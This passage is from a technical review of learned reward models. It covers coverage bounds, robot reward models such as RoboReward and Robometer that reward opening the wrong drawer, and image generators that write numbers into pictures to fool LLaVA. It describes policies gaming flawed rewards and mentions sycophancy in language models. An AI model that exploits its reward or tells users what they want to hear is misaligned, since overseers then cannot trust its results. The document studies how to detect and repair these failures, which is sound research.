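| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the model that looks better on the first set of states is worse on the second. The second set exists only after a policy has trained on the reward, so an engineer choosing between the two models before that training would choose the wrong one.

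### How much a low error guarantees

A short calculation shows when low error on the data is enough. Write $D(s,a)$ for the share of the data at each state-action pair and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learned reward's average absolute error on the data, and let $J$ and $\hat J$ be the true and learned reward per step. Then

$$\lvert \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\rvert \le \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\,\lvert\hat r - r\rvert \le C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}.$$

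The best policy for the learned reward, $\hat\pi$, scores at least as high on it as the truly best policy $\pi^*$. Applying the inequality to both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon.$$

If the data include every state-action pair, the ratios are finite, and a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error $\varepsilon > 0$, some datasets allow complete failure. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a useless policy visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. The learned reward can be 1 on those pairs when the true reward is 0, and its average error can still be below $\varepsilon$. The useless policy then ranks at least as high as any other under the learned reward.

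If fast spinning makes up one step in 10,000 of the data and the policy always spins, $C_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 10,000. An average error of 0.001 then gives a bound of 10 or more, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. Accuracy on comparisons is weaker evidence than a small $\varepsilon$, because it measures only how often the learned reward puts the totals of two whole runs in the right order.

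The expert's runs were in the data, so $C_{\pi^*}$ was probably modest. The problem was $C_{\hat\pi}$, which depends on what the faulty reward favours. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two conditions. An ordinary method needs all-policy coverage, meaning data on everything that any candidate policy might do, whereas a pessimistic method, which ranks options by a cautious lower estimate of their reward, needs data only on the good policy it is meant to match.

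Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the difference can persist however many comparisons there are, even when the true reward is a linear function of known features and people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They gave a problem with four actions and a way of sampling comparisons for which the true reward of the action with the highest fitted reward is on average at least 0.1 below the best action's, for every number of comparisons $n$ above 1. The pessimistic version's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

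A simpler example with three actions shows how this can happen. Actions A and C have true rewards of 1 and 0, and B lies in between. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of A with C. The person picks C by chance with probability $1/(1+e)$, about 0.27. If that happens, the best fit to that one answer puts C above A, so the policy chooses C and loses 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and collecting more comparisons of A with B does not reduce it. A pessimistic method subtracts a large allowance from C's estimated reward because the estimate rests on one answer, so it chooses A.

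This example needs an unlucky answer, as in the experiments with noisy users. But the labels behind the spinning arm were all correct, and the error came from the network extrapolating a weak trend beyond the data. The bound with $C_{\hat\pi}$ covers both cases.

Numerical ratings would not remove the need for coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting rewards directly with fitting the difference in reward between two actions in the same situation. Taking differences cancels any disturbance that affects both actions equally. A joint's speed would not cancel, because it differs between the two runs in a pair. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because differences can also be noisier to estimate.

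### Keeping the policy near the data

Because the bad policies had strayed from the reward's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for doing so, but the policies did even worse than without the penalty. To calculate the penalty, they trained a discriminator to tell the reward's training data from the states that a policy had visited while training on that reward. They used it to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10.

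The discriminator stayed fixed while the new policy trained. It was a second learned function inside the reward, and Tien and colleagues conclude that it gave the agent one more thing to exploit. A fixed discriminator has learned to detect only the old policy's departures from the data, so an agent that departs in a different way could get a low penalty together with a high learned reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success with a discriminator that they kept retraining alongside the policy. Their method rests on a theorem about a learned or hand-written reward that has correlation $r$ with the true one under some base policy. Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the two rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. For any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does,

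$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy. The derivation splits the learned reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $u$, so that $\tilde z = rz + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$. Under the base policy, $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Taking averages of the equation under $\pi$ and solving for the average of $z$ gives the bound.

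Suppose $r = 0.9$ and a policy raises the learned reward by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward has risen by at least 1.25. If $\chi^2 = 100$, the lower bound is −2.6, so the true reward may have fallen. Staying close to the base policy preserves the guarantee but rules out any better behaviour that lies further away.

In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy's true return was −72.6 (in thousands), and training on a flawed reward without a penalty lowered it to −599. With the $\chi^2$ penalty on changes in which states and actions the policy visits, the return was −47.6. A KL penalty on the same changes did almost as well, at −48.9, so the use of KL divergence was probably not why the penalty failed in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Penalising only changes in how the policy chooses actions did not improve on the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin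 at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far out of range.

The insulin reward was hand-written. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report results for the one that did best under the true reward. Someone with only a learned reward could not choose the strength that way.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead refits the reward model as the language model changes during training, giving more weight to stored comparisons that resemble the language model's current output. This produced better summaries and chat answers than baseline methods. The method collects no new labels, so it could do little about behaviour like the spinning, which hardly appears in the stored data.

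### Choosing better comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues had stopped the exploits they saw in Atari by adding new labels on the agent's latest behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried the same approach for 50 rounds. In each round they took ten runs from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the stored runs, and updated both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy stayed poor. This shows that a few comparisons of the latest behaviour may not be enough. It doesn't show that continued feedback fails in general, because the experiment, which they call a preliminary exploration, used only brief updates in each round.

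A query can show behaviour the agent has never produced. The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) synthesises varied runs for a person to label. Runs from a policy trained on the current reward rarely reached unsafe states, so reward models trained on them could not accurately separate good, neutral and unsafe states. Models trained on the synthetic runs were more accurate. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, also vary the environment. They sample several rewards that fit the answers so far, work out what a robot would do under each, and ask the person to rank the results. In Feeding, a signed distance and an absolute distance would both fit the early answers. A query built from the two would show one spoon stopping at the mouth and another going past it.

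Chen and colleagues worked with a fixed set of recorded runs, so they could choose only which runs to compare. Their benchmark includes the rippling glass of water and tasks in which the misleading cue is the goal's position or the key's colour. For example, the goal is in its usual place in 90% of training environments but can be elsewhere at test time.

The IMPEC method keeps the runs in a ranked list. It picks the next run by how much knowing its rank should reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then finds the run's place by insertion sort. Placing a run in a list of 15 takes at most four comparisons if there are no ties, and shows where it ranks against all 15. With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC achieved an average true return of 17.65 on a task with lava to avoid, against 8.70 for standard preference learning. On the simplest task, an empty room, the return was 18.13 against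 12.90. Every method did badly on a task about finding the right door.

Chen and colleagues had five runs per method and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other methods that actively chose pairs to compare were often no better than the baseline. IMPEC may also be sensitive to noise, since one wrong answer during sorting can misplace a run relative to many others. If no recorded run stops away from the goal, no ranking of those runs can teach the model that stopping there is worthless.

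### Asking for a reason

A comparison shows which run is better but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". In the main test, a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube always has the same colour within a task, and at test time the colours are swapped.

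A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns each run into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part along $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training makes the contribution of $\phi_\parallel$ explain the person's choice and penalises any difference in the contribution of $\phi_\perp$ between the two runs. If colour ends up in $\phi_\perp$, it can no longer explain why one run beat the other.

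The table gives accuracy on image inputs after the colour swap.

| Training method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task at a time | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Preferences, four tasks together | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Preferences with reasons, four tasks together | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The first reward model for pulling was right on every test pair before the swap but only 5% afterwards, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on colour. Much of the improvement came from combining tasks, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. The rest came from the reasons. In a version with numerical inputs, supplying reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on the picking task from 0.540 to 0.783.

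A program wrote all the reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. A reason also identifies a feature but doesn't specify how the reward should depend on it. For example, "The spoon is closer to the mouth" would have been a correct reason for most of the choices in Feeding, and a model that used the signed distance would have fit that reason on nearly every recorded run.

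## Robot reward models that credit moving the wrong object

Most of the reward models so far served a single task, so each new task required new data and a new model. In 2026 several groups trained general-purpose reward models for robots. These take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and estimate how well the robot followed the instruction. They start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, so engineers can apply the reward models to tasks outside their training data.

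The instruction also makes a new kind of error possible. If a reward model doesn't identify which object the instruction refers to, a robot can earn reward for performing the right action on the wrong object.

### RoboReward and Robometer

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to watch a whole episode and score it from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Most available recordings showed successful demonstrations, so the team had to create failures. They gave some videos a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. The training set combined these examples with real successes and failures scored by people, for a total of 45,072.

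The test set contained 2,831 episodes with human-checked labels. RoboReward 8B, the 8-billion-parameter model, was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, by 0.906.

Lee and colleagues give three examples of Gemini's mistakes. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but gave 2 to a video in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. When the team asked Gemini to describe the first video, its description listed the objects correctly but also included the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. They suggest that Gemini fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

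These errors affect training. With a real robot arm, RoboReward 8B raised success at moving the monkey from 5% to 50%. Gemini's scores raised it to only 10%, and a person's scores raised it to 75%. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. Lee and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to how useful a reward model will be.

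*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Its 4-billion-parameter model estimates the progress so far at each frame, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also estimates which one follows the instruction better.

Frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets the progress label $t/T$. This label makes no sense for a failed attempt, so training uses failures in comparisons that rank a demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task. Other comparisons pair a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, or with a video of a different task. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

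Liang and colleagues tested how well Robometer ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. None of the models tested had been trained on the recordings, which came from three institutions. The measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

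On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while success with RoboReward 4B reached 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give the maximum reward for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. The robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

### Both kinds of outcome rise together

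Robometer had the same fault. In the preprint *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied wrong-object failures, in which a robot performs the requested action on another object and fails the task. Their main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and they counted an episode as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled that drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task.

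The policy first learned to imitate successful demonstrations. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 episodes per run, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. Other runs used RoboReward 8B, Robometer's published training recipe, or the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator also labelled the outcomes, so the evaluation depended on no learned model. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

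| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 is within the margin of error. All five Robometer runs, and three more on a second machine, increased both outcomes. Over eight runs for each reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than true completion (95% interval about ±3.3 points). Since only the reward differed between the two sets of runs, it must have caused the difference.

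Robometer's recipe combines the progress estimates with a rule that ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second drawer layout and a policy that had already been trained on learned rewards. Over five runs, they compared each test episode before and after training on Robometer. Among episodes in which the robot had previously opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 episodes went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went the other way. Training therefore taught the policy to open drawers more often, including the wrong one, rather than replacing correct behaviour with wrong behaviour.

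The effect carried over to a real robot arm in a physical copy of the scene. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies there without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a wide interval, about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any run trained on true completion.

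If the true reward depends only on opening the middle drawer, this isn't reward hacking as defined earlier, because the true reward went up. A designer who also wants the robot not to open the wrong drawer has a different true reward. If a wrong opening does as much harm as a correct one does good, the 10.9-point rise in wrong-object failures outweighs the 10.2-point gain in success. The success rate alone doesn't show this, because opening the wrong drawer and doing nothing both count as failures.

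### How overall accuracy hid the fault

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 512 episodes from before training, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good.

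Suppose there are $n_1$ wrong-object failures and $n_2$ other failures. Write $A_1$ for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, and $A_2$ for the AUROC between successes and other failures. Every comparison sets a success against one kind of failure or the other, so the overall AUROC is an average weighted by their numbers:

$$A = \frac{n_1 A_1 + n_2 A_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. Robometer separated successes from other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914, but hardly separated them from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539. The weighted average is

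$$\frac{72 \times 0.539 + 352 \times 0.914}{424} = 0.850.$$

The overall figure depends mostly on the easy cases, in which the robot barely moved anything. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked every such failure below every success.

With the second drawer layout, Robometer did rank wrong-object failures above successes. Across 20,992 episodes from before, during and after training, its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, but its overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

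The average error that Lee and colleagues used to rank models can hide a fault in the same way. The earlier examples of low average error, such as the spinning arm, involved behaviour that was rare in the reward's test data. Here the untrained policy produced the faulty cases in 14% of its episodes, and separating them from other failures was enough to expose the problem.

### Which drawer the instruction means

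Luo and colleagues tested how Robometer used the instruction by changing only its text and keeping the videos the same. The changed instructions are counterfactual inputs, like the edited gridworld moves. The table gives average scores over 3,584 episodes from before and after training.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
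| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores all fell to almost zero when the instruction was unrelated, so it uses the text to identify the type of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored videos of the middle drawer opening higher than videos of the top one. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, giving 4.91 out of 5 to videos of the middle drawer and 4.83 to videos of the top one.

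This error probably comes from the training data, because in successful demonstrations the robot nearly always moves the object named in the instruction. "A drawer is opening" therefore predicts progress about as well as "the middle drawer is opening", just as a lit brake light predicted braking. This applies to any reward model that takes its labels from the order of frames in successful videos, including the one in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

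Robometer's comparisons between different tasks include mismatched instructions, but a video of another task usually also differs in scene or action, so the model can reject it without distinguishing two drawers. RoboReward changes the instruction and keeps the scene the same, which should be more useful, although it evidently didn't prevent the error. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

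### Why a lower-scoring failure can become more common

On the first drawer layout, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64. It may seem that training should then favour successes. To see why it increased both, consider a standard model of training in which a policy seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. It chooses a distribution $\pi$ over whole episodes, or rollouts, to maximise

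$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward of a rollout, KL is the measure of distance between distributions used earlier, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Define a new distribution that multiplies the starting probability of each rollout $\tau$ by its exponentiated reward:

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

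Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(q/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = q$, so the best policy is $q$, the starting policy with each rollout reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Now group the rollouts by outcome. If outcome $c$ had probability $p_0(c)$ at the start, its new probability is

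$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]} \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the average reward of that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all rollouts. The approximation uses $e^x \approx 1+x$ and holds when the penalty is strong. In that case, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher. Luo and colleagues credit earlier work with finding the same condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

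In this invented example, a policy succeeds in 20% of episodes, moves the wrong object in 15% and achieves nothing in 65%. The reward model always gives these outcomes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.295. Reweighting gives the shares below.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Success (score 0.7) | Wrong object (score 0.6) | Nothing (score 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
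| 0.4 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 31.4% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0.0% |

Wrong-object failures nearly double before they decline. At first, episodes that achieve nothing keep the average low. As these become rarer, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common. Once few episodes achieve nothing, the average rises above 0.6 and successes begin to replace wrong-object failures.

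Relying on that decline in practice would be risky. In the example each outcome has a single score, but real scores vary within an outcome. Weak penalties favour the highest-scoring rollouts, and if those are mostly wrong-object failures, stronger optimisation replaces successes with them, which is reward hacking in the usual sense. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4.

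Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the 512 episodes from before training until their average reward had risen by as much as it did in the Robometer runs. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The direction of the changes can be predicted from the starting policy alone, but the sizes are not true forecasts because calculating them requires the reward gain that training reached. The formula is also an idealisation, since reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training the whole policy can produce new ones.

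### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked whichever one was now in the same place. Robometer's scores also depended on position. The table shows its average scores for the starting policy's stacks when the decoy was a similar red.

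| Position the cube came from | Target stacked | Decoy stacked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stacking the cube from the second position instead of the first raised the score by 0.15 to 0.18, while stacking the correct cube instead of the decoy raised it by only 0.03 to 0.06. A policy trained on this reward should learn to stack whichever cube is in the second position.

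Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements. With the target in the first position and the nearly red decoy in the second, they expected wrong-object stacks to increase. With these two cubes swapped, they expected no increase. The third arrangement kept the target in the first position but alternated between the nearly red and blue decoys. They again expected no increase, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so the first position earned more reward across both decoys.

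All three predictions held. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in each of the others. Training on the simulator's record of true success eliminated wrong-object stacks in every arrangement.

These predictions needed a different comparison from the one used in the drawer task. There, a wrong-object failure could replace any other episode, so its score had to be compared with the overall average. In stacking, choosing one position over the other trades target stacks for decoy stacks, so their scores must be compared with each other. Using the overall average would have given the wrong prediction in the swapped arrangement, where decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes averaged 0.34, yet training eliminated decoy stacks. Applying the rule therefore requires some knowledge of how the policy makes its choices.

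Luo and colleagues propose the rule as a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, scores the episodes with the reward model, and compares the average scores of the three groups. This took between 120 and 512 episodes in their studies, compared with 5,040 in one training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the episodes by watching videos. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and in seven of those they made the prediction in advance. However, the nine studies come from one team and cover only two simulated tasks, and the engineer has to think of the wrong-object category before looking for it.

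### Putting the other objects back

If wrong-object failures get their score from the movement of an object the instruction doesn't mention, undoing that movement should remove the score. Luo and colleagues tested this by editing the videos. After an episode ended, they restored the simulator's record of each of the eight frames and returned every unmentioned object to its starting position, leaving the robot and the requested object as they were. They re-rendered the frames and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction.

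The result is a counterfactual video input. The table compares Robometer's average scores for the starting policies' episodes in the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had increased.

| Outcome | Original frames | Other objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, success | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Drawer, wrong object | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Stacking, success | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stacking, wrong object | 0.67 | 0.01 |

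Successes kept almost all of their score, while wrong-object failures lost most or all of theirs. This is more direct evidence than the AUROC, which showed that Robometer confused the two outcomes but not which part of the picture caused the confusion.

The edited score can also be the training reward. On the drawer task, training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement, it raised success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong-object stacks. On the real robot, policies trained this way in simulation had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer score, and success rates were nearly equal.

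Two control experiments support the explanation. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames a second time without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the new rendering alone had not helped. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25, because the robot had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

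The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can save, edit and redraw the scene, and a list of the objects the instruction refers to. The robot's policies benefited because they were trained in simulation. Training on a physical robot would require editing real camera images, and the edits might introduce new cues, as blurred patches did in some saliency maps. Even in a simulator, edited frames can show impossible scenes, such as a gripper pulling at a handle that is no longer there. Such images were probably absent from the reward model's training data, so its scores for them need checking too.

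Putting objects back removes the reward for disturbing them but doesn't add a penalty, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the right drawer would get the same score as one that leaves the glass alone. The method would also remove useful evidence from tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid covering the requested object. It can't correct errors about the requested object itself, so a toy monkey held above a towel would still look as if it were on the towel after the edit.

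### Other repairs

A simpler approach is to score each video under two instructions and subtract one score from the other. In the instruction table above, successes get $0.679 - 0.747 = -0.068$ and wrong-object failures get $0.619 - 0.602 = 0.017$. The difference ranks the failures above the successes because neither score captures whether the robot moved the correct object.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on simulator labels to recognise success at the drawer task. Using it as the reward on the second layout raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's output did no better than the classifier alone. However, the classifier needed 384 labelled episodes for this one task, and people use general-purpose reward models to avoid this labelling for each task.

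Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, address a different fault in the training labels. When a vision-language model both scores videos and compares them in pairs, its answers often conflict, and the video with the higher score may lose the direct comparison. The team found that the comparisons agreed better with human judgement, so they adjust the scores as little as possible until none contradicts a comparison. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

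This reduced conflicts in the training labels from 20.15% to zero. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected labels and on questions about what the videos show scored 77.96% on the team's benchmark, close to GPT-5 mini's 78.09%. The questions might help a model tell similar objects apart, but the score correction alone can't, because it treats the comparisons as correct. If the labelling model judges opening the upper drawer to be as good as opening the middle one, Wang and colleagues' method will make the scores match that mistake.

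## Image rewards that favour written numbers, saturated colours and distorted objects

Researchers increasingly fine-tune text-to-image generators with learned rewards. Unlike a robot arm, a generator controls every pixel that the reward model receives, so it can learn to produce almost any cue that raises its score.

### Training a generator on a reward

In the simplest description, the prompt is the state, the finished image is the action, and the episode ends when the reward model scores the image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, divided the process more finely, because a diffusion model makes its image gradually. It starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes some of the noise at each step until it reaches the finished image $x_0$, which took 50 steps in their experiments. The probability of ending at a particular image is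 very hard to compute, but the probability of a single step follows a simple Gaussian formula. Black and colleagues therefore treated each step as an action and gave the reward $r(x_0,c)$ for the prompt $c$ only at the end:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. Following this gradient makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely. Black and colleagues first subtracted from each reward the average reward for the same prompt. If three images for one prompt score 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24, training favours whatever distinguishes the 0.30 image from the 0.24 image, even if that has nothing to do with the prompt.

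Later methods do this with less computation. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that needs only finished images and their rewards, and that was 3 to 25 times as efficient as an earlier method. More efficient training will presumably also lead sooner to images that exploit a reward model's flaws.

### A written number in place of six turtles

Black and colleagues wanted to reward images for matching their prompts without collecting new human labels. They had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, a text-similarity measure. This worked well for scenes such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original generator never drew successfully.

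When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like that number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the lettering as the requested number, so the image could earn a high reward with the wrong number of turtles. The spelling only had to be close enough for LLaVA to recognise. Black and colleagues present this as an example and don't report how often it happened.

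When the generator was trained with rewards based on LLaVA's descriptions, nearly all its images also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. Only the second would mean the reward is at fault. Testing LLaVA on a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene would help to distinguish between these explanations.

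They had no general way to prevent such exploits, so they looked through the images by hand and kept the last version of each generator before its output began to deteriorate.

### Why vision models read text as content

Many vision models rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors. Training brings each image's vector close to its caption's vector. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so reading helps match images to captions. But a written word can also move an image's vector towards the word's meaning, whatever object the image shows.

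*Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarises research that traced this to particular attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the network. In the later layers of CLIP's image network, these heads copy information about text into the summary vector that CLIP compares with captions.

The weakness matters for rewards because LLaVA uses a CLIP network to process images, and several preference reward models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly written words mislead such models in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". Each model had to choose between the object and the word. In a control version, they covered only the writing with the note's colour to isolate the effect of the text.

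| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, the version used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

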